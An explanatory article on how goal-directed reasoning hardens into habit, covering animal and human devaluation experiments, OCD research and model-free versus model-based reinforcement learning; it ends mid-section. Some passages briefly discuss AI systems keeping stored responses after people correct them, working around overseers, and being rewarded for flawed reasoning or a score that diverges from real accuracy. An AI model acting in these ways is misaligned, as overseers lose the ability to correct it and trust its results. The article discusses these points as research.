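# Compiled habits in learning agents: how goal-directed reasoning becomes fixed behaviour, and what that costs for alignment

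## Background: working out an action and storing it

A learning agent can choose an action by working it out or by running a response it stored earlier. To work it out, the agent starts from a goal and a picture of the world and considers which action would achieve the goal. When it runs a stored response, a familiar cue triggers an action that worked before, without that reasoning. People, other animals and AI systems do both. A stored response takes less computation, but the agent may keep using it after the reason for it has gone.

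*Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* (Watson, van Wingen and de Wit, 2018) gives the everyday example of someone who has moved to a new office, gets into the car meaning to drive there, and through inattention drives to the old one. The driver has not forgotten the new address and does not want to visit the old building. On the account the paper adopts, months of commuting have linked a cue, such as the car, directly to a response that used to lead somewhere good. The driver can also choose more slowly, by considering where a turn leads and whether they still want to go there. Normally this evaluation influences the action, but in a rush the direct link can start the turn before the driver has evaluated the outcome. Such slips are easy to produce in a laboratory but not especially common there. In a fast button-pressing task, the median participant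 made 5 slips in 72 chances, though one person made 47.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward by trial and error. An *agent* is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as the driver, a robot or a language model. A *state* is the agent's current situation, such as waiting at the second roundabout at twenty to nine. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. *Reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. A *policy* is a rule, stored in a table or a network, that gives an action for each state. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) write it in *Predictive representations* as $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

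*Value* looks further ahead than reward. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{average of } \left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right) \text{ when the agent starts in } s \text{ and follows } \pi$$

The average is over everything that might happen. The rewards on the first, second and third steps are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

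*Planning* is choosing an action at the moment of decision by predicting the outcomes of the available actions and comparing their worth. It requires a model of the world that predicts which state is likely to follow each action and how much reward that state will bring. With enough time, an agent can run such a model forward to answer almost any question about the future. An agent with little time does better to store, or "cache", a few answers in advance, though it then has no answer to the questions it did not cache. Carvalho and colleagues point out that planning and caching respond differently to change. When a route closes or a place loses its worth, a planner usually needs to correct only the part of its model that covers that place. A cached value sums up all the reward expected from a given point onward, so one closure can make many cached values wrong, and the agent then has to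 relearn them.

An agent pursues an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else and a *terminal goal* for its own sake. For nearly everyone, reaching the office is an instrumental goal. Reward, which is what the training procedure counts, is different from both kinds of goal. The trained agent may or may not pursue reward, or anything at all.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system uses its abilities in line with what people intend and value. Stored responses matter for alignment because people correct a system by changing an instruction, a fact or the goal itself. A system that plans will include the change in its next calculation if it learns of the change and accepts it, but a system running a stored response may keep doing exactly what it did before. Stored responses may also help alignment, since a system that mostly repeats familiar routines does less calculating of any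 sort, including the sort that might lead it to work around its overseers.

### How a language model learns what to do

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside its network, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting model knows a lot but is not very useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training, gives the example of asking a model that has only been pretrained for the capital of France. The model may reply by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training text.

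Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. For each example the procedure raises the probability of the tokens that the expert wrote. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and a *grader* scores them. The grader may be a person, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer, or a program that checks a sum or runs a test on some code. The update makes high-scoring attempts more likely next time. With $x$ for the request and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, the two stages maximise different things:

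$$\text{demonstrations: } \sum_{n} \log \pi_\theta(t_n \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}) \qquad \text{reinforcement: } \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x, o)\right]$$

On the left, $t_1, t_2$ and so on are the expert's tokens. On the right, $o$ is the model's own output, $R$ is the grader's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the outputs the model might produce. Engineers call the model the policy at this stage because it now determines which action is taken. The name fits the definition above, since a trained network is a stored rule that gives a response, or a probability for each response, in every situation.

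The order of the stages matters, because reinforcement can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. Verma describes an agent built to answer questions using a search engine. Its first queries were so malformed that every attempt failed in the same way and got the same score, so there was nothing to reinforce. After a few hundred demonstrations, some attempts succeeded and learning began. At the scale of these experiments, reinforcement then mostly made the model choose its better options more often. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries fell by about three points. The runs used between one and eight processors, so they are weak evidence about the largest models, but they show that storing can look from outside like a narrowing of behaviour towards whatever scored well.

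Behaviour that scores well in training may not be what the developer wanted. In another of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the *chain of thought*. A model can use this text to lay out options, predict what each would lead to and pick one. That is planning by the definition above, which makes it harder to describe the model as just a store of responses. But training shapes the reasoning too. Demonstrations can include an expert's reasoning as well as the answer, and the model learns to imitate both. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that when a program then checks only the final answer, reinforcement strengthens any line of reasoning that ended in a correct one. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer therefore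 gets as much credit as sound reasoning. So a model may reason afresh about the case in front of it, or it may reproduce a style of reasoning that was rewarded in training, and the text can look similar either way.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a warehouse robot comes to a junction. The parcel on the left is worth 10, the parcel on the right is worth 6, and the robot can fetch only one per trip. After enough trips, it has learned to go left.

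Then the customer cancels the left-hand order, so the parcel on the left is now worth 0, while the one on the right is still worth 6. The corridors and the robot's driving ability are unchanged, and the warehouse computer has notified the robot of the cancellation. When the robot next arrives, does it go left or right? What would it need to have stored, or to work out on the spot, to go right?

The set-up includes the notice because even a perfect planner would go left without it, and the example would then test only whether the robot had been informed.

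### Four claims that come apart

Suppose the robot goes left. Saying that its reasoning has hardened into a habit combines at least four claims: that going left first served a goal, that the robot stored this response, that the response is fast, and that it is insensitive to something relevant. Each can be true while the others are false. Psychologists use *habit* more narrowly, for a learned response that is triggered by a cue and does not change at once when its outcome loses its value or no longer follows from the response. They test for habits by outcome devaluation, making the outcome worthless after training and seeing whether the action stops. *Compilation* means turning the results of reasoning into a stored response that no longer carries out the reasoning.

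Researchers studying "automatic" behaviour have already faced this difficulty. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (Hommel, 2019) discusses a proposal that lists eight features of automatic behaviour, including being fast, unintentional, unconscious and independent of goals. A behaviour can have some of these features without the others. *Automaticity revisited* endorses this conclusion, drawn by the psychologists Moors and De Houwer, and adds that researchers should therefore state which feature they mean.

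An experiment that Hommel describes shows that the marks of automatic behaviour don't always occur together. People pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, which appeared on one side of a screen. The side was irrelevant to the task, yet brain recordings showed people preparing the hand on that side, which looks automatic. The preparation vanished when the circle appeared before the instructions about colour. The response was quick and unintended, but it still depended on the person having taken on the task. Hommel concludes that nearly every action is both willed and habitual, and that the contrast is ill-conceived. This seems right as a warning against sorting whole actions into willed and habitual ones, since the driver who turned towards the old office was also carrying out an intention to drive to work. But computing an answer still differs from looking one up,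 and a single journey can involve plenty of both.

Stored behaviour doesn't always begin as a means to a goal. A blink at a puff of air is stored and very fast, but nobody ever worked it out or adopted it for a purpose. Verma's search agent is a less obvious case. Its demonstrations showed people searching, finding the results thin, and searching again with a better query. The trained model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had copied the appearance of a search from people who had a purpose in searching, but had not learned when a second search was worthwhile. A response can also serve a goal without any reasoning behind it. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note that useful behaviour can emerge in a purely reactive system with no explicit model of the world. The robot could have learned by trial and error alone that left is rewarded,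 in which case it had no reasoning to compile.

People can also store an action through a single decision, without long practice. For example, someone can decide in advance that "if I pass the pharmacy, I will go in". Psychologists call this kind of plan an implementation intention. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes an experiment in which people followed a moving target while reacting to certain signals. Those who had made an if-then plan reacted faster to the critical signals than the others did, and followed the target just as well.

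Speed is probably the least reliable sign of the four. Stored procedures can be slow, as when a pilot works through a written checklist, and planning can be fast. A robot with a two-branch map can plan its route in less time than it takes to start a wheel turning. Reasoning is often slow, however, and Lange and Kording link that slowness to amortization, which means doing computation once in advance so that approximate answers come quickly later. But measuring how quickly an agent responds does not measure whether it disregards the outcome. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared a test in which old cues called for new responses with a test in which some outcomes had lost their value. Given more time to prepare, people made fewer habitual errors in the first test and more in the second. Those raw counts do not correct for how readily people pressed a key at all, which could account for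 part of the difference.

A stored response can adjust to a change if something in the situation signals the change and the response has come to depend on that signal. Skilled movement is practised and quick, but *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* notes that a skill is also meant to stay adaptable within its setting. In *From Controlled to Automatic Processes and Back Again*, Fabio, Caprì and Romano (2019) trained 120 young adults on a sequence until they performed it automatically, and found that contextual cues made the automatic performance more flexible.

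Planned behaviour can also look like habit. A robot that plans every trip from an out-of-date order list will go left because the list makes left the correct choice. Experimenters can mistake planning for habit in a similar way. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that if a procedure doesn't fully remove an outcome's value, people who keep working for it will seem to be acting out of habit when they are still pursuing something they want.

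Ignoring part of a situation can also help. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a runner who puts on her shoes when she finishes her morning coffee. She may never consider that she is not in the mood, and she gets her run. Her mood is a real part of the situation, but she might well have given it too much weight if she had deliberated again. The robot is wrong to ignore the cancelled order, because fetching that parcel now earns nothing.

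## Habits and goal-directed actions: the tests that separate them

Psychologists test directly whether an action still depends on its purpose, because neither its speed nor long practice can settle the question. Their tests go back to Anthony Dickinson, who set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The agent must believe that the action will produce a particular outcome, and it must currently want that outcome. A goal-directed action should stop if either the belief or the desire is lost, but a habit should continue because it is a direct link from cue to response that includes neither.

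Outcome devaluation removes the agent's desire for the outcome but not its belief that the action produces it. In *contingency degradation*, the outcome stays as attractive as before, but the experimenter makes it arrive at least as often when the agent does nothing as when it acts. In the warehouse example, cancelling the order is a devaluation. A degradation would be a new conveyor belt that brings the left-hand parcel to the packing desk. The parcel would still be worth 10, but the robot would gain nothing by going down the left corridor, so a goal-directed robot that knew about the belt would go right.

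### Why the lever stops paying

Adams and Dickinson introduced the devaluation test in 1981, with hungry rats that pressed a lever for food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, the rat learns that pressing the lever brings pellets. Then, while the rat is in its home cage, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less desirable to it, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses.

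In this last stage the lever delivers nothing. If it still delivered pellets, a rat with only a link from cue to response would press, receive a pellet that now disgusts it, and press less from then on. The experimenter couldn't tell this rat, which had simply been punished, from one that had foreseen the bad outcome. Without pellets, the rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets make it ill, because it has never experienced the lever and the illness together.

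Psychologists call testing without reward *extinction*. Any animal presses less once the food stops coming, so the count for spoiled food has to be compared with a count for food that the animal still wants. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports such a comparison. The mice drank their fill before each of two tests, once of the flavoured drink they had earned by pressing a lever and once of a different flavour. They drank similar amounts both times, so general fullness could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned, which indicates that their pressing was goal-directed.

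### Rats, levers and lesions

Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. *Investigating habits* describes the experiment, which used lithium chloride to make the food repellent. Rats whose training stopped soon after they had mastered the task then pressed less, while rats with much more training kept pressing. Dickinson argued in 1985 that repetition gradually makes an action autonomous, meaning independent of the value of its outcome.

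Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on the reward schedule used in training. A *ratio* schedule rewards the animal after a certain number of presses, while an *interval* schedule rewards the first press after a certain time. Animals trained on interval schedules are less sensitive to devaluation, probably because they get little evidence that pressing faster brings more food. If every tenth press delivers a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many pellets. If a pellet becomes available about every ten seconds, a rat gets about six a minute whether it presses once or three times a second.

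Long training doesn't always produce a habit, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many devaluation studies found no habit after extensive training, and cites a classic study in which rats learned two actions that earned two different foods. De Wit and colleagues point to later work in which having a choice of responses during learning was enough to keep rats goal-directed. The clear demonstrations of habit come from experiments with one lever and one food, so a claim that practice turns actions into habits should include that restriction.

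Lesions, which are deliberate injuries to small regions of the brain, provide stronger evidence for two separate processes. In 2004, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine began a series of lesion studies on the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control action (reviewed in *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*). Rats with damage to its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, remained goal-directed even after extended training, while rats with damage to its inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, developed habits early. Killcross and Coutureau found a similar division in the prefrontal cortex in work published from 2003. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports that damage to the prelimbic area made rats insensitive to the outcome's value regardless of how long they had trained, while damage to the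 neighbouring infralimbic area made them more sensitive to it.

These results support the idea of two processes, but they also show a weakness in the devaluation test. An intact rat fails it after long training, but a rat with prelimbic damage also fails it after very little training. The second rat has hardly had time to build a strong habit, so it has presumably lost some of its ability to let the outcome guide its action. Both rats can press the same number of times, so the number of presses alone can't be used to distinguish a strong habit from weakened goal-directed control.

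### Overtraining in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the overtraining effect in humans. People in a brain scanner saw abstract images and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the keys with no snacks on offer. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just overeaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

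De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, two of them close copies of Tricomi's.

| Task | People | Shorter and longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue |
| Tricomi's snack task, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
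| Tricomi's snack task, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

To devalue the shock, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant that no more shocks would come there. Responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still at risk. To devalue the noise, they removed one earpiece, and to devalue the coins, they announced a stock market crash that made some currencies count against the player. In all five experiments people worked less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any of them. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training adjusted about as well as those with the least. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were roughly four times as likely if training made no difference to the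 adjustment as if it did. This is moderate evidence that longer training has no effect within a few days of practice, but we can infer little from it about someone who has driven the same route to work for years. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

The Amsterdam experiment also showed that pressing could feel automatic and still depend on which snack participants wanted. Participants with three days of training were more likely than the other group to say that they had pressed without having to remember to. But in a quick follow-up test, where each image appeared for less than a second, both groups pressed about 22 times out of 27 chances for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

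One possible explanation for the failures was that Tricomi's participants had been in a noisy and perhaps stressful scanner, which might have weakened their deliberate control. Gera and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment in a scanner, and also found no effect of training length. Pool and colleagues found none either in a 2022 study across several laboratories. However, both teams noticed that most of their participants had barely adjusted their behaviour after eating their fill. They concluded that a single day of training on this task is enough to form a habit, so two more days add nothing.

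*The evaluation of devaluation* tests this conclusion against the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the snack. The experiment replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that stood for money, then devalued one of them by telling participants it would now reduce their payment. Among 107 people, training length again made no difference to the average adjustment. This time 71 people adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. If one day were enough to make a full habit, changing the reward should not have mattered so much. Strong adjustment was also more common after long training (40 of 52 people) than after short training (31 of 55), which is the opposite of what habit theory predicts.

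The same paper reanalyses data from Pool's and Gera's teams and finds that people whose liking for the snack had dropped less also changed their pressing less. The correlations were weak (0.20 and 0.28), so incomplete devaluation probably explains some of the persistence but leaves much of it unexplained.

A larger brain-scanning study makes it harder to attribute the rest to confusion. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, tested 199 people who swiped left or right for silver and gold coins. After devaluing one coin, they gave everyone a free choice between the two and excluded the few who did not clearly prefer the one that still had value. Of the 108 healthy participants they analysed first, 53 then still spread their swipes fairly evenly over both coins. A classifier used activity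 during training in the left posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the rats' dorsolateral striatum, to predict who would do this. It was right for about 63% of the 108, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. It also did better than chance on 36 other healthy people and 55 psychiatric patients.

Those 53 people may well have formed real habits. But every participant had the same amount of training, so the study can't show that repetition produced the difference. People may have differed from the start in how they approached the task.

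### Changing what the action causes

Contingency degradation offered a way round the trouble with spoiling a reward, because the reward keeps its value. Researchers measure the contingency as the difference that acting makes to the chance of the outcome:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people. In training, pressing a key in a given second brought coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing brought nothing, so $\Delta P$, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now brought them with probability 0.9, so $\Delta P$ was −0.3. Over a 120-second block of the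 test, someone who pressed every second could expect 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed could expect 108.

Each person practised with one cue for 24 such blocks and with another for only 6. The extra practice made no difference. In the first experiment, presses per second fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practised cue and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The two later experiments also found no difference, even when Molinero and colleagues looked only at each person's first test with either cue. In the second experiment, nobody had met such a change before that test, so they could not have learned to expect one.

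Unlike devaluation, this test is limited by having to deliver rewards, since the change is in when they come. Nobody told the participants about the change, so they had to discover it while the experimenters were already counting presses. Someone who has not yet noticed the change has a good reason to keep pressing, and the people who persisted most tended to be those who still believed that pressing brought the coins. A drop in pressing might also be partly due to new learning during the test.

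### What time pressure uncovers

The human results so far could mean that a few days of practice store little, or that they store a response people suppress when it no longer suits them. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters limit the time people have to suppress the response. In 2019 Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys for particular cues, then taught them to press different keys for some of the cues. According to Molinero and colleagues' summary, practice made people press the old keys more often when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Extending practice from days to weeks added little.

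*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports the same pattern on a slower timescale. People had to switch between two sets of learned behaviours. Those with more practice favoured the familiar set more strongly in responses made after about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. The late responses count against the idea that overtraining had simply tired people out or weakened their control, because a general weakness should have shown at both times.

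Both experiments changed which response was correct but not what the outcome was worth, so they show a stored response competing with a new rule. This is somewhat different from a response that does not depend on its outcome's value. Luque and colleagues found weaker evidence of habit in a true devaluation test. After three days of training, participants still chose well, but when they had half a second or less to respond, switching from a heavily practised response slowed them more than switching from a less practised one. With four seconds to respond, the difference disappeared.

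This evidence suggests that a few days of practice do store a response in people, but that healthy adults can usually override it when they have a moment to think. This also helps explain why ordinary tests fail to detect the stored response, since only having to refrain from pressing is about as easy as stopping can be. Du and Haith, whose argument Molinero and colleagues take up, suggest that deciding whether to press may need a very large amount of practice to become habitual, if it ever does.

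### Strong habit or weak control

If the stored response and the ability to override it both affect behaviour, then a person who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have an unusually strong habit or unusually weak goal-directed control. The devaluation test gives only one measure, so it can't separate these two explanations. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that the test defines habit and goal-directed control in terms of each other.

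The difficulty has practical consequences in psychiatry, where researchers have used these tests to explain obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients repeat acts such as washing or checking, often knowing that they are pointless. In one experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but they were more likely to keep working for outcomes they had been told were now worthless. Many took this as a sign of excessive habit.

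Some of the evidence fits that reading. In a shock-avoidance task, patients and healthy people did equally well after three trials per cue. After 30 more, the patients made more needless responses, as if they had formed a habit faster than normal. De Wit and colleagues suggest instead that both groups formed the same habit and only the healthy group could suppress it. Their own failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining indirectly support this explanation. If more practice doesn't make healthy people fail the test, then failing it is a poor measure of how strong someone's habits are.

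Gillan's patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, and their failures correlated with gaps in this knowledge but not with how well they had learned to respond to the cues. Johri and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first 108 participants, all healthy. Knowing which swipe earned which coin predicted goal-directed behaviour, while knowing which swipe went with which cue did not predict habit. A person who can't say what outcome an action earns does not meet Dickinson's belief condition, so devaluing the outcome should have little effect, even if the habit is weak.

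The strongest reply came from Vaghi and colleagues, who used contingency degradation. Their patients knew as well as healthy people how much their actions mattered, yet responded more than healthy people when the actions mattered less. This looks like habit overriding knowledge. But Molinero and colleagues noticed that the extra responses occurred mainly when the contingency was low but still positive. If pressing has no downside and slightly improves the chance of a reward, the sensible policy is to press all the time, so the patients may have been following a better policy than the healthy people.

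Brain imaging evidence is also split between weak goal-directed control and strong habits. One scanner study of obsessive-compulsive patients linked their failures to overactivity in the caudate, a region associated with goal-directed control, and found no difference in the putamen. But de Wit and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that the habit network is involved in Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence. Weak goal-directed control seems the better-supported explanation of the obsessive-compulsive results, but the support is not secure and the explanation may not apply to other disorders. A failed devaluation test shows that an action persisted after its outcome lost value. Attributing the failure to a strong habit requires further evidence, such as an effect of training length in people who knew what their actions earned.

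### A devaluation test for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose running the experiment on language-model agents, where an experimenter can measure or change things that are out of reach in a patient. They have published the design but not yet run it. The agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an otherwise identical copy trains for a long time, so differences in temperament or history cannot confuse the comparison. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless. The test gives no feedback, for the same reason that the rat's lever delivers no pellets.

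If the agent keeps working for the worthless outcome, three further measurements should show why.

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the path from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Insensitive after short and long training alike | Poor | Still insensitive |
| Excess habit | Insensitive only after long training | Intact | Sensitive again |

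The results of the rat experiments closely parallel this table. Prelimbic damage made rats insensitive whatever their training, as expected from weak control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive after training that would otherwise have produced a habit. Silencing the path from cue to response should have this effect if the habit causes the insensitivity.

Language models, unlike rats, are trained on a great deal of text about habits, including descriptions of this very test. A model might therefore produce the textbook pattern because such patterns are common in its training text. Schulz and Scheuber add two controls to address this. First, they ask models from other developers to predict the agent's behaviour in advance. If those models correctly predict the habit pattern, observing it doesn't show whether the agent has formed a habit. Second, they give an untrained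 copy of the agent a written account of the training. If that copy behaves the same way, a description was enough to produce the behaviour, so the result can't be attributed to the training itself.

Silencing part of the network avoids much of this problem because the input stays the same, so the agent has no new text from which to infer what it is supposed to do. Schulz and Scheuber find research on helplessness encouraging. Animals become passive after shocks they cannot escape, and for decades psychologists thought the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another theory is that passivity is the default and animals with control over the shocks learn to suppress it. Both theories predict the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, in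 a new task, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had any control, which supported the theory that passivity is the default.

The two ways of devaluing the outcome differ for a language model. An announcement tests whether the agent uses a statement in front of it, a situation similar to a user correcting an instruction. A silent drop in reward can affect the agent only if the experience changes its weights or remains in the text it is working from. If neither happens, the agent cannot know about the loss, so its persistence would not be evidence of a habit.

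Silencing the path from cue to response gives the most informative measurement, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because researchers must first find such a path, separate from whatever the agent uses to work out consequences. In rats, the two depend on anatomically distinct regions that a surgeon can reach, but a language model might use many of the same components for both. Schulz and Scheuber accept that where researchers can't tell the two apart, they have to rely on the behavioural measurements, and only on those whose results the other models had failed to predict.

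## Model-free learning and why it is not the same as habit

A devaluation test shows whether an action still depends on its outcome, but not what the agent has stored. Drawing on reinforcement learning, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that an agent acting out of habit looks up a stored value, while an agent acting towards a goal plans with a model of the world. This matched "habitual" and "goal-directed", two terms from psychology, with "model-free" and "model-based", two terms from computing. Many researchers now use the matched terms interchangeably. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), for instance, describe habitual behaviour as typically model-free in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*. If the match were exact, any system trained by plain trial and error would be a system of habits,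 and we could tell from a system's training method how it would respond to a change of goal.

### Two ways to find the worth of a turn

Both methods estimate a quantity written $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as it can afterwards. A model-free learner keeps a stored estimate for each state and action, and corrects it after acting. The best-known rule for this is Q-learning:

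$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent has reached, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest stored value among the actions $a'$ available there. As before, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracket is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it had stored. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes. The rule keeps only a single number and discards what the reward was and where the action led.

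A planner computes the same quantity when it needs it:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability, according to the agent's model, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward the model predicts there. The sum runs over every possible next state. The planner computes the $Q$ on the right by applying the same formula one step further ahead, and so on until the task ends or time runs out, rather than looking up a stored value.

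In the warehouse, each trip ends when the robot collects a parcel, so there is no later reward to add. Before the cancellation, both methods give a value of 10 for left and 6 for right, provided the model-free robot has tried both turns often enough. When the cancellation notice arrives, a planner sets $R$ for the left-hand shelf to 0, recalculates the values as 0 for left and 6 for right, and turns right at once.

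The model-free rule cannot use the notice, because it changes a value only after a trip. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first wasted trip to the left changes the stored value from 10 to $10 + 0.1(0 - 10) = 9$. Further trips bring it to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, so the robot wastes five trips before the value of left falls below that of right, which is 6. If it makes no trips to the left, the value stays at 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, one wasted trip is enough, since it lowers the value to 5, but a single unlucky trip could then also overturn a sound preference.

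The number of wasted trips also depends on the robot's past experience. If it had turned right only once, the stored value of turning right would have risen from 0 to just 0.6, and the robot would waste 27 trips before turning right again.

Values stored further from the reward take even longer to change. Suppose the robot also has a stored value for leaving the loading bay towards the junction, which is 9 with $\gamma = 0.9$. On the first trip after the cancellation, this value doesn't change, because the best stored value at the junction is still 10 when the robot gets there. On the second trip it falls only to 8.91.

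This accounts for the main result of the devaluation experiments. A rat may know that pellets now make it ill, but the stored value of pressing the lever doesn't change until pressing has again produced a pellet. Daw, Niv and Dayan's simulations also reproduced the effect of long training, and its absence in rats that learn two actions for two foods. On their account, relying on stored values isn't irrational, because stored values and planning both serve the same reward, and each approximates a calculation that would take too much computation to do in full.

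They treated the two methods as strictly separate to keep the model simple, and noted that programs often combine them. A program may search a few steps ahead and then use stored values for everything beyond. Such a program plans, but it can still fail to respond to a devaluation. If the robot searched only as far as the junction and used the stored value of 10 from there, its plan would lead it to drive towards a cancelled parcel.

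### The two-step task

A devaluation test usually gives one measurement, after training has finished. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that separates planning from model-free learning on every trial. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial they first chose between two Tibetan characters, each of which led to its own usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other character's usual screen 30% of the time. On the second screen they chose again, and this choice paid either money or nothing. The chances of payment drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

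Trials in which an unusual transition leads to a win are the most informative. Suppose character A usually leads to a pink screen and character B to a blue one. This time A leads to blue, and the person wins there. A model-free learner that reinforces whatever preceded the win will favour A. A planner will raise its estimate for blue and favour B, which usually leads there. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the value of A rises by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ and the value of B by $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$.

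| Last trial | Model-free learner's first choice | Planner's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Unusual transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on the transition, as expected of a planner. The effect of winning was reliable in 14 of the 17 participants and the effect of the transition in 10. A model that mixed the two kinds of value fitted the choices better than a model using either kind alone, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on planned ones.

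The scans were harder to reconcile with two separate systems. Researchers had associated activity in the ventral, or lower, part of the striatum with model-free prediction errors. In this experiment the activity also reflected planned values, more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues suggested that predictions from a model might help train the model-free store. An agent trained this way could later repeat the choices it had reached by planning without planning again.

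### What the task measures

The task gives people little reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both strategies with their best settings and found that the planner won 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner 55.8%. Random choices win 50%. Someone who looks model-free on this task may therefore be able to plan but have found that it isn't worth the effort. In a simplified version with more predictable transitions and larger differences between good and bad options, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner 59.4%.

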